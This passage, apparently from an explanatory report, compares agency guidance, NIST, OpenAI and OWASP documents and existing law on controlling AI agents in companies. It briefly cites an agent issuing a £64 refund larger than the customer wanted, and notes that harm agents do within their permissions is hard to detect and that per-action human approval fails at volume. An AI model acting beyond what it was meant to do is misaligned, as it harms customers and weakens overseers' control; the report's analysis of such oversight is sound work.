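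NIST has already moved some way toward this view. Its January request listed the behaviour of uncompromised models as one of three kinds of risk. OpenAI's definition of an agent incident covers any failure or misuse that caused, or plausibly could have caused, an unauthorised effect, and it doesn't require an attacker. It is unclear whether the £64 refund meets that definition, because the payment was within the finance department's limit but more than the customer wanted.

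Reid and colleagues think companies can reuse many of the controls they use to manage people, including separate duties, limited permissions and audit trails. But a company can't dismiss or sue an agent. The agencies also accept that controls designed for people don't always work for agents.

The two sides mostly agree about which controls to install first. Established practice is good at limiting damage but much weaker at detecting harm that an agent does within its permissions. The clearest failures so far came from companies that hadn't applied established practice. Adapting it won't help people review actions faster, so under either view, requiring them to approve every action will fail at high volume.

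### Advice and binding rules in December 2026

None of these documents creates a legal duty. The agencies describe their guidance as general and warn readers not to treat it as legal advice. NIST asked for comments and summarised them. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the OWASP and OpenAI documents are voluntary.

Companies still have to obey laws that were not written for agents. The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under a market-access rule for brokers that applied whatever software the firm used. Privacy laws cover customer records whether a person or an agent reads them. Contracts can also bind companies, as Salesforce's token requirements bind its partners.

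OpenAI says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, a position that benefits OpenAI as a seller of agents. Reid and colleagues consider the law less settled. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to work out who should pay when many reasonable actions by several organisations' agents together cause harm.
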